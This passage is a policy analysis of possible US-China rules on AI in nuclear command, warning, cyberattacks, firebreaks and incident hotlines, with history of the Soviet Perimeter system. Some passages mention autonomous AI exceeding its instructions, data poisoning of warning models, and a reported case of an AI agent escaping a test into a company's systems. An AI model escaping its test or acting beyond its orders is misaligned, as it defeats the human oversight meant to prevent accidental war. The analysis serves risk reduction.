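*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) has a similar gap. Shanahan, a retired American general, writes that AI must never supplant human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. This covers the crews who carry out the order as well as the leader who gives it, but not the officers who assess an alarm.

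AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such rules forbid something no leader would do anyway, and that this is why Biden and Xi agreed so easily. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that AI enters nuclear decisions at many points in a large human-machine system, and that a machine taking over the launch decision is only a small part of the problem. His point answers the objection if the definition covers those other points, but a definition limited to the launch order would still be open to it.

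### No AI attacks on nuclear command systems

Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an order. Jiang's similar proposal, made in September, would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and add protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

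Two other versions restrict what the two countries may do to each other's systems, as well as what AI may do on its own. In May 2026 Jiang proposed that they refrain from attacking "each other's AI systems within NC3", including by corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggested in his own reply to Sisson adding to the Lima sentence a pledge "not to use AI to interfere" with each other's nuclear command.

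These formulas sound alike but would permit different attacks:

| Attack on a nuclear command network | Sisson: only humans may start an AI-enabled attack | Jiang, May 2026: no attacks on AI inside the network | Kahl: no use of AI to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hits an AI system | Forbidden, though the owner may call it an accident |
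| An officer orders an AI agent to attack | Allowed | Forbidden if it hits an AI system | Forbidden |
| A human hacker poisons a warning model's data | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An AI agent spies but changes nothing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Sisson's version restricts states the least because it would prevent only accidental attacks on nuclear command by a runaway program. States could still attack deliberately, which could be just as dangerous if the victim feared losing the ability to retaliate. Jiang's version, a general ban on attacking nuclear command, would require Washington to give up more. He describes Chinese concern about an American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable an enemy's missiles before they fire, partly by cutting their command links. The ban would rule out much of that strategy against China.

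The last row may matter most in practice, since both countries spy on each other's networks and the victim can mistake spying for preparation to attack. A rule that did not cover espionage would be easier to accept but would not settle the most likely dispute.

The main objection is that an attacker may not know what counts as nuclear command. Jiang himself notes that the systems are spread out and include civilian and dual-use equipment, and he wants the two sides to work out how to tell such equipment apart. Sun thinks separating nuclear from conventional systems is often infeasible, since missiles, bombers and satellite links may serve both purposes. He would focus instead on judging what an activated system is meant to do.

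The two governments could exchange a short list of protected systems, but an enemy could use the list to choose targets. A ban on AI-initiated attacks against any military network would not require a list, but it would be much broader, and neither military is likely to accept it soon. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests a milder start with voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. These would describe conduct, so neither side would have to name its own sites.

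### Limits on AI in early warning

Few of the proposals contain a rule for warning systems. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and wants the two countries to look for red lines that both can accept, but does not say what they should be. Jiang comes closest to a technical requirement when he recommends "parallel systems to avoid single points of failure".

States could apply that idea to warning with a sentence such as "Neither side will treat a missile attack as confirmed until two different kinds of sensor, each with separate software, have reported it." This rule would keep one faulty program from producing two matching false alarms.

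It could also cause a government to miss more attacks. The example sensor used earlier detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. If a government needs two such sensors to agree, it will miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. If it needs any two out of three to agree, it will miss only 0.03%, but false confirmations will occur on about three days in a million instead of one. These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which the separate software is meant to ensure.

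An enemy who knew the rule might jam or destroy one kind of sensor before attacking, so that it could not confirm an alarm from the other. A third kind of sensor makes this harder. The rule could also let the president act on other evidence, including the sudden loss of the radars, and only forbid the system from presenting an unconfirmed alarm as fact. But confirmation takes time, and a missile from a nearby submarine may not leave enough.

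The rule would not catch errors in slower intelligence analysis, where there may be no second sensor to check against. If a model misclassifies a troop exercise as preparation for war, for example, radar data cannot show that the classification is wrong.

Some American authors would prefer more AI in nuclear command and warning. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the US military should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Planners could do this in peacetime under a confirmation rule, but it would be riskier in a crisis, because the models in Payne's games readily chose nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* expects AI to enter American early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first. It accepts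 that better detection could strengthen deterrence, provided the military manages hazards such as automation bias and exploitable software.

### Firebreaks between AI and nuclear escalation

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. They urged governments to work with AI developers and avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations, according to Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who spoke at the meeting there. This is a general aim, with no test for telling reckless use from careful use.

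Kimball's own article goes further by proposing the automated "firebreaks" described earlier. He does not specify a design, but one of Jiang's scenarios shows where a firebreak could go. In it, a country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. A firebreak could let the defensive AI close ports and isolate computers on its own network but block it from acting on other networks.

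A firebreak would stop a fast exchange between two machines, but not a slower escalation in which people approve every step. An intruder could also trigger it to disable a country's defences or delay its orders. Engineers could limit that danger by blocking only actions that a machine starts and keeping orders from people on a separate path.

Jiang proposes a simpler measure, a ban on unmanned platforms carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would begin by keeping such platforms out of disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries about a worldwide ban and eventually a treaty. The ban would remove the risk that a nuclear-armed drone misreads its surroundings or loses contact with its base. It would need careful drafting, because a ballistic missile in flight is also an unmanned vehicle. It would matter most to Russia,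 whose Poseidon drone is the best-known weapon of this kind.

### A hotline for AI incidents, and when to use it

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline over which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. There is a partial precedent in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose work the United States and Russia extended to cyber incidents in 2013, according to War on the Rocks. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the US-Russian hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But he was complaining about deliberate conduct, and an AI hotline would have to carry admissions of error.

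Qi has the most practical design. He would give the channel a narrow task, which is to establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave blame for later. Each message would follow a short template:

- the time window of the incident
- the sector affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
- any signs that someone has faked the evidence
- what the sender has done to contain it

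Governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Xiao lists broad categories such as major AI safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models and significant AI-enabled cyber events. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns and a definition of a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI. Terms like "major" and "genuine" leave each government to judge what qualifies, and a government embarrassed by an incident will tend not to report it.

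Sisson's more exact classification separates technical failures, such as an error nobody can identify, from government uses of AI that disrupt or destroy a system, either intentionally or by accident. Kahl wants the two countries to adopt common definitions of these uses. Such definitions would help investigators, but they make a poor trigger for a call because people may not know in the first hour whether an action was intentional. A usable threshold has to depend on what technicians can see, such as which network is affected and whether anyone can still control the program.

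The threshold also has to avoid producing either too few reports or too many. Suppose, for illustration, that technicians find 200 AI anomalies a year in sensitive networks, and two are serious.

| Threshold | Serious incidents reported | Minor ones reported | Notices a year | Notices that concern a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 100% | 100% | 200 | 1% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | About 12 | 15% |
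| High | 50% | 1% | About 3 | 34% |

With 200 notices a year, the receiving officers would soon stop reading them closely. The high threshold makes each notice more alarming and still leaves half the serious incidents unreported. The medium threshold produces about one notice a month, enough to make a call seem normal, which helped several of the older military channels.

A hotline for AI incidents would prevent some accidents from looking like attacks, but it would not help against a government that lies. The strongest objection is that Chinese officers have refused American calls until their leaders settled on a response. A fixed template reduces what an officer has to decide, and the two sides could agree in advance that a duty officer may always answer "received, checking". Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also sees a gap between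 the companies and universities that understand advanced AI and the officials with authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* likewise warns that the two governments lack the offices needed to develop and carry out agreements.

The hotline itself also needs protection. Kahl proposes that the two sides agree on ways to verify text and voice messages and promise not to use AI to imitate official ones. Jiang adds that new hotlines should still work when an attack has paralysed power and communications.

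### Exchanging tests and failures

Kahl proposes that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons systems, along with documents on their testing processes, but "not code". They would also announce exercises that involve AI and share safety lessons afterwards. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) proposes moving discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details.

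Sun proposes keeping detailed logs of AI errors, including failures by a missile defence system to recognise an incoming threat. These logs would help a military tell whether an error came from the model's own limits or from outside causes. If the two countries compared logs, one might learn of a fault before its own system produced it. Such exchanges could prevent repeated mistakes that neither side wants, but not a deliberate attack or a new kind of failure.

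Kahl acknowledges the usual objection to openness, and a log of missiles that a warning system failed to detect would indeed be valuable to anyone planning an attack. After fixing an error, each side could tell the other what type of error it was and how it was fixed, but withhold the inputs that caused it. This information would be less precise but still useful to engineers.

Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes requiring military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. No nuclear-armed state is likely to admit foreign auditors to its command centres. Domestic auditors with security clearances are more realistic, and each state could give the other a summary of its auditors' findings.

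### An AI agent in the network: the first hour

Suppose that during a week of high tension over Taiwan, American technicians find an AI agent in a network that carries messages to missile crews. The agent is copying files and does not seem to have changed anything. It could be a Chinese operation, a Chinese agent that has exceeded its orders, the work of criminals, or an agent that escaped from a company's test. Xiao cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got out of a test and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

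Without an agreed rule, the technicians isolate the agent within minutes and commanders switch to backup links. Because the commanders can't be sure that orders will get through, they may raise the alert level of the missile and bomber forces. China may notice and respond. Analysts spend the rest of the hour examining the agent. If it runs on a Chinese model, that proves little, because anyone can download the openly available Chinese models.

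Each proposal would change something different:

| Rule | What changes in the first hour | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of human control | Officers must see the evidence themselves before they report an attack | Who sent the agent |
| Sisson's rule on starting attacks | China would be in breach only if its agent attacked without a human order | Deliberate attacks, which the rule allows |
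| Kahl's ban on AI interference | If the agent is Chinese and has disrupted anything, Washington can demand its removal without proving intent | Whether copying files is interference |
| Confirmation by separate sensors | A missile alarm that arrives through the infected network does not count until another source confirms it | Whether outgoing orders would arrive |
| Firebreak | American defensive software contains the agent but cannot strike back | A human decision to retaliate |
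| Hotline with a threshold | Washington sends a notice by, say, minute 15, and Beijing checks its own agents | Whether a denial is true |
| Exchange of failures | Technicians may recognise a fault that the other side has described | Faults nobody has seen before |

Under Sisson's rule, Beijing would have to say that an officer had ordered the attack to show that it had complied, and that would alarm Washington more than an accident would. Kahl's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who gave the order.

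The hotline would help most if China could do more than deny responsibility. If the agent was Chinese and Beijing sent a command that shut it down, the Americans could see that it had stopped. Beijing would also lose its access to the network, which a government about to attack would be reluctant to give up. The shutdown would not prove the intrusion was accidental, but it would reduce the immediate danger whether or not it was.

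Calling also has a drawback for Washington, because a notice reveals to the intruding agent's owner that the technicians have found it. Qi's template limits what the notice reveals by including the affected sector but not the particular network.

If a missile alarm sounded at minute 40, the confirmation rule would matter most, because it is the only rule that would change how much officers believed the alarm. They would already know that the infected network might carry forged data, and the rule would require them to look for a source outside it.

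### Where Chinese and American authors differ

They differ most clearly on no-first-use. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe it would simplify nuclear command and relieve time pressure, and so address the underlying cause of the AI danger. Qi also calls for mutual no-first-use. They reason that a state that never plans to strike first, and trusts its weapons to survive an attack, does not need to act within minutes on an uncertain warning.

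Kahl's list does not include a no-first-use pledge. Kimball proposes a weaker commitment, asking states to agree that the "sole purpose" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A government could accept this statement of purpose and still fire first if it believed that a nuclear attack was about to begin. The United States has long avoided a no-first-use pledge, partly because it promises to defend its allies with nuclear weapons.

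The Chinese argument also has a gap. A no-first-use pledge would not stop a government from launching on a false alarm, because that government would believe it was firing second. Kimball's other suggestion, to give up plans for prompt retaliation, addresses that mistake more directly, and a state could adopt it with or without the pledge.

The proposals also differ on how much to disclose, though the differences follow nationality less closely. Kahl and CNAS want technical and working-level exchanges. Sun wrote in 2026 that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons would be hard to achieve in the near term, and he advised the two governments to deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Yet his earlier reply to Sisson suggested advance notice of AI deployments and joint crisis simulations. Jiang would share whatever fail-safe measures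 the two sides can discuss openly. China has the smaller arsenal and so more reason to fear that details about its command system would help an enemy destroy it, which may explain some of Sun's caution.

American authors disagree about what the official talks are for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two of them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo expects a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines. Rules on nuclear command fit the mechanism Triolo expects much better, because they restrict what a military does with AI and leave both countries free to develop it.

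## Under what conditions would states comply?

A nuclear-armed state is most likely to comply if its weapons can survive an attack, because its leaders then have time to let people decide. Compliance is also more likely if those leaders fear losing control of their own forces, and if a domestic law or institution makes the promise hard to drop. These conditions make states more likely to follow a rule that humans decide on nuclear use. They do much less to encourage compliance with limits on AI in strategic warning, where states would give up more by complying and outsiders would rarely notice a breach.

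### Why a government might automate

Fear of a strike on the leadership is probably the strongest reason to automate a launch. If a country's leaders die before they can give an order, it may never retaliate, even if most of its missiles survive. An enemy who believes this has more reason to attack. The fear became more concrete in 2026, when, as Yuan notes, American and Israeli strikes on Iran devastated its top leadership within hours.

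An automatic launcher would tempt a government more in a severe crisis than on an ordinary day. Suppose the launcher falsely registers, on one day in a million, that a nuclear attack has killed the country's leaders. If the chance of a real attack of this kind is one in ten million on an ordinary day, the launcher would fire by mistake ten times for every real attack. If that daily chance rises to one in a thousand in a severe crisis, it would respond to 1,000 real attacks for every mistake.

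These numbers are illustrative, and the crisis figure makes the machine look too reliable. Conventional fighting could cut communications and damage sensors, which would make errors more likely. If the error rate also rose to one in a thousand, half the launches would be mistakes. Still, a government that had sincerely rejected automatic launch for decades could come to want it within a week.

Short decision time mainly threatens promises about warning, because it gives governments a reason to speed up the detection and assessment of an attack.

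A state may also automate because it thinks its rival is doing so or is planning to attack. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that almost all the officials interviewed had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Satellite photographs showed them that American missile silos stood close together and were poorly protected. They concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant to be fired first.

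Analysts have even less evidence to work with when AI is involved. Yuan describes a Chinese concern that neither side can tell what the other's AI decisions are based on or predict what its systems will do. Each side can therefore imagine the worst and find no evidence against it.

### Perimeter, the supposed doomsday machine

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate after losing its leaders. The best evidence points to a communications system with people in charge, although popular accounts call it the "Dead Hand" and often describe a computer that would launch the missiles by itself.

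Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs how the Soviet command system would have worked. The sources are mostly memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, so some details are uncertain. The sequence was roughly as follows:

1. In peacetime, the command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. After a warning of attack, the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
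3. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything.
4. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still choose not to retaliate.
5. If explosions had occurred and both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were lost, a reserve command post could issue the order.

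Perimeter was one way to transmit that order. Its rockets would fly over the country and radio the launch command to the silos, bypassing the levels of command in between.

This helps to explain why some writers call the system partly automatic. West Hawaii Today (2012) uses that term in an article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped to perfect Perimeter. In Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig accepts that missiles could probably leave their silos without action by local crews, but he denies that Perimeter ever had an automatic response. On his account, the system automated carrying out a launch order but not the decision to give one.

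| Claim about Perimeter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rockets could transmit launch orders to silos | Well established |
| People in a reserve post could order retaliation after the leaders were lost | Well supported, but only after a preliminary command and confirmed explosions |
| One man in a bunker would have a launch button | Reported by *Wired* magazine, as summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation; the operators' real freedom to decide is unknown |
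| A computer would order the launch alone | Officials proposed this in the 1980s; Podvig finds that the system never operated that way |
| Russia has modernised the system | An Interfax headline quoted by the blog Russian Defense Policy makes this claim; how the system works today is not publicly known |

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automatic system had not received enough attention. The leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary, since a secret system could not deter anyone. His complaint is good evidence that no such system existed at the time, and Podvig concludes that the leadership never gave the idea enough support.

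Soviet leaders kept people in charge of launch decisions even while officials around them feared an American first strike. They could do so partly because they expected enough weapons to survive to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. This is a single case involving a cautious collective leadership, but it is the best historical evidence that a state that fears attack can refuse automatic launch without a treaty.

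The Soviet Union got no credit for its restraint because it never tried to explain its procedures to the United States. Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed the explanation. The Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism.

Russia may now depend more on its warning systems. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a ballistic missile attack. A 2024 revision extends this to a massed launch or take-off of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be intended to create uncertainty, and he sees no sign that the reasons for waiting have changed. But if Russia plans to launch on warning, it would find it harder to accept a rule that slowed the assessment of an alarm.

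### China's move towards launch on warning

The Pentagon believes China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, similar to launch on warning. Korda (2026) summarises the evidence in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars can probably confirm the alert later.

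If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, an alert at minute four leaves 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave only six to eleven minutes. China does not need machine learning to act in that time, but a state that plans to launch that quickly has a strong reason to save time wherever it can.

In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could rapidly launch many missiles from silos. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising this capability for the rest of the decade.

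The Pentagon's assessments of China are a rival's, and some are hard to check. It says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists could not find enough evidence for this in commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have relied on spies or intercepted messages. The Pentagon also blames corruption for some Chinese weaknesses, including silo lids that did not work properly. A leader who has discovered such faults has good reason to want people to check an alarm before acting on it.

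China's willingness to limit AI in warning may depend on American systems that are not used for warning. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued AI could upset the nuclear balance by making China's retaliation less credible, even without destroying its retaliatory force. For instance, AI could help the United States track mobile missile launchers. The report warned that this could push a state to strike early or deploy unsafe AI.

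The paper also suggested safer responses, such as deceiving the enemy's AI or attacking its sensors. Deception need not break any of the proposed understandings, but attacking sensors could, because some of the American satellites and communication links involved may also serve nuclear warning. A promise not to attack command systems would therefore limit one of China's alternatives to launching early.

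### American modernisation

The United States is replacing much of its Cold War command equipment while its military rapidly adopts AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI for 15 kinds of task, including command and control and decision support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later promised to put leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network in the department, according to Lawfare. Officials did not say in either announcement that a model would assess nuclear warnings, but both plans make it easier for the staff who assess them to get access to one.

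Missile defence creates the tightest deadline. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told senators in May 2026 that the planned Golden Dome system would have "an autonomous element". In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he describes a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch.

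Chinese satellites reportedly need about that long just to detect a launch, and no president could hold a conference in that time. The rule that humans decide on nuclear use would not apply, because the interceptor is not a nuclear weapon. But if software mistook a space launch or a missile test for an attack and shot it down, the other country might think a war had begun.

Governments that fear for the survival of their nuclear forces have options besides giving machines authority. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman cites, warned that AI and better sensors could make American submarines easier to find, and suggested considering truck-mounted missiles as a supplement. New missiles are expensive and may alarm a rival, but they reduce the pressure to decide quickly.

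### Why leaders keep the decision for themselves

Few leaders would welcome automatic launch, because it would take the country's most important decision away from them. General Cotton of US Strategic Command has said that AI must never make such decisions for people. According to Podvig, Soviet designers tried to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

A government that fears losing its leaders can also delegate authority to people. India's published nuclear policy provides alternative chains of command for retaliation. British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders to follow if the government has been destroyed. Such arrangements have their own dangers, since an officer can misjudge the situation or act without authority, but an officer can also doubt that an attack is real.

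China's centralised system gives Xi Jinping an especially strong reason to oppose delegating launch decisions to AI. The Communist Party commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A Chinese arms control white paper of November 2025 says that "relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control to prevent "unauthorized actions". A program that could launch a missile on its own would threaten the Party's authority as well as China's safety.

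Centralisation could also leave Xi with firm personal control over the launch order but fewer people who feel able to tell him that a warning is wrong. Dozens of senior Chinese officers have lost their posts in recent anti-corruption investigations, and a leader who distrusts his generals may like software that brings him information without going through them. RSIS adds that as power has concentrated around Xi, it has become less clear whether China's nuclear scientists, who have argued for restraint in the past, still influence decisions.

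### What holds governments to the promise at home?

The United States has put part of the promise into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, lists three of these safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, checks on messages from commanders, and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

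Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the provision as keeping nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", but the sentence Congress passed is narrower. It protects the execution of a decision but not the president's ability to judge the information behind it. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that it allows AI in early warning. Congress also wrote it as a statement of policy, which sets a direction but usually carries no penalty.

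One advantage of the law is that a new president needs Congress to repeal it, but can unilaterally drop the broader pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

| American rule | Status | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Law | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out an order | AI in warning and advice |
| 2022 review | Policy of the previous administration | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Which actions are "critical" |
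| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon directive, updated in 2023 | Human judgment over autonomous weapons | Cyber operations, which it excludes |
| S. 4113 | Senate bill | Use of AI to carry out a nuclear launch or detonation | Warning |
| Coons bill | Senate bill text of June 2026 | Ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch systems off | Time needed to do either |

Directive 3000.09 shows how easily an internal rule can change. Michael told senators that it "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies should change more often than before, citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the fighting in Iran. The Pentagon had just asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. A rule that officials expect to revise regularly gives a foreign government little assurance, even though an updated directive could be clearer or stricter.

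Some members of Congress want firmer limits. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that is not under meaningful human control, but it did not become law. A newer Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to carry out a nuclear launch. A text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) requires that operators be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system that shows it.

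By July a U.S. Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House and Senate must still agree on a text before the rules can become law.

Neither China nor Russia has a publicly known equivalent of section 1638. China's white paper is a statement of policy, and its language on human control, unlike the earlier Lima sentence, does not specifically mention nuclear weapons. Party discipline can enforce an order from Xi very effectively, but no legislature or court is likely to hold him to it. Russia's doctrine has the president decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which is also a form of human control, but the president issues the doctrine and can change it.

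Non-binding promises have more support in domestic law in some states than in others. An American official can point to a statute, whereas a Chinese or Russian official depends on the leader's continued support. Outsiders therefore have fewer signs, such as a repeal or a public hearing, that a Chinese or Russian promise is weakening, though this does not mean that either state is more likely to break one.

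### New leaders, gradual drift and commercial suppliers

A change of president can weaken an informal promise without anyone rejecting it. RSIS gives the example of the 2023 American declaration on responsible military AI. The Trump administration had not withdrawn it by October 2025, but American officials seldom mentioned its principles. The Lima understanding has not yet been through a change of leader in China. Its association with Xi protects it while he rules but may weaken it under a successor.

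A state can gradually drift out of compliance without a change of leader. Suppose officers take ten minutes to examine an alarm, and each yearly software update cuts that time by 10%. After ten updates they would take about three and a half minutes, though nobody would have ordered them to stop checking and no single update would look like a breach. A numerical minimum could expose this. If officers had to spend at least five minutes with the raw data, they would fall below the limit at the seventh update.

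Commercial suppliers can speed up drift because they replace their models often and sell the same products for ordinary office work. Staff who use a model every day to summarise reports may start using it to summarise intelligence too. In June 2026 a House committee approved a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster approval leaves less time to test how officers behave with each new model.

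China also relies on civilian technology. Yuan mentions military robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Robot dogs are far removed from nuclear command, but they show how quickly a commercial model can enter military equipment.

Suppliers can also help a promise last by writing limits into their contracts, and their employees may notice or report a forbidden use. This protection is weaker if the military can run a copy of the model on its own network without the supplier's help, or can switch to a less demanding supplier.

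The same House bill would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents across the Pentagon. Although the programme is domestic, it would also support international incident reporting, since Washington cannot promptly tell Beijing about an incident that its own officials have not recorded.

### Nuclear states outside the deal

The United States and China cannot always limit their systems against each other without also limiting them against other rivals. American early-warning satellites watch for Russian and North Korean missiles as well as Chinese ones. If Washington reassured Beijing by not using AI to assess the satellites' data, it would also give up any benefit from AI in warning of a Russian attack. China likewise has to consider India and Russia. Any improvement in Chinese warning may lead India, and then Pakistan, to seek faster systems.

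Trust is also harder with more rivals. In the earlier example, two states each preferred restraint if the other held back, and each needed to believe the other was more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose a state has two rivals, and a breach by either would harm it as much as a breach by both. If it thinks each rival is 70% likely to hold back, and their choices are independent, the chance that both hold back is only 49%, so it would automate.

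Having more than one nuclear rival affects a state's willingness to follow some rules much more than others. The United States could promise not to let AI attack Chinese command systems without promising the same to Russia. It could also report incidents to China alone. But a limit on AI in its warning systems would apply to every rival. A rule that humans decide on nuclear use would too, but the United States would give up little by following it, whichever rival it faced.

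A third country can also cause a false accusation. If its AI agent got into a Chinese command network and imitated American methods, Beijing might conclude that Washington had violated the understanding. A notification channel would help only if China were willing to ask the United States about the intrusion before responding.

### How four possible rules compare

The ratings below are judgments for the period to the end of 2026. They assume that there are no inspections and that the rule on attacks still allows humans to order an attack. "Self-interest" means a state's reasons for following a rule even if its rival did not.

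| Rule | Self-interest | Cost of restraint | Visibility of a breach | Domestic anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | **High.** An automatic launcher endangers its owner and takes power from the leader. Fear of a strike on the leadership is the main exception. | **Low.** Survivable weapons and reserve commanders can preserve retaliation without a machine. | **Low.** A state could change the setting inside a bunker, and outsiders might learn of it only from a spy or a launch. | **Medium.** US law covers the execution of an order. China has Party command and Russia has its doctrine, but neither has a known law on AI. |
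| No autonomous attack on command systems | **Medium.** A runaway attack could start a war that nobody ordered, but states want to be able to attack quickly. | **Low to medium.** Human approval slows an operation but does not rule it out. | **Medium.** The victim may find the intrusion but struggle to prove who sent it or whether a person ordered it. | **Low.** The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber operations, and China and Russia have no known specific rule. |
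| Limits on AI in warning | **Mixed.** False alarms endanger the owner, but better software could prevent some of them and save time. | **High.** China is building up its warning systems, and the limits would also apply against third states. | **Very low.** Software that filters data looks the same from outside as software that does not. | **Low.** US law permits AI in warning. The 2022 pledge covers "informing" the president, but its present status is uncertain. |
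| Notification of AI incidents | **Medium.** A prompt notice can prevent retaliation for an accident, but it may expose a fault or an intelligence operation. | **Low to medium.** States keep their systems but give up some secrecy. | **Medium.** The other side can notice a missing report only if it discovers the incident itself. | **Low, possibly rising.** The House bill would create internal reporting in the Pentagon. The Pentagon says China has shown no appetite for talks on missile launch notices, a simpler measure. |
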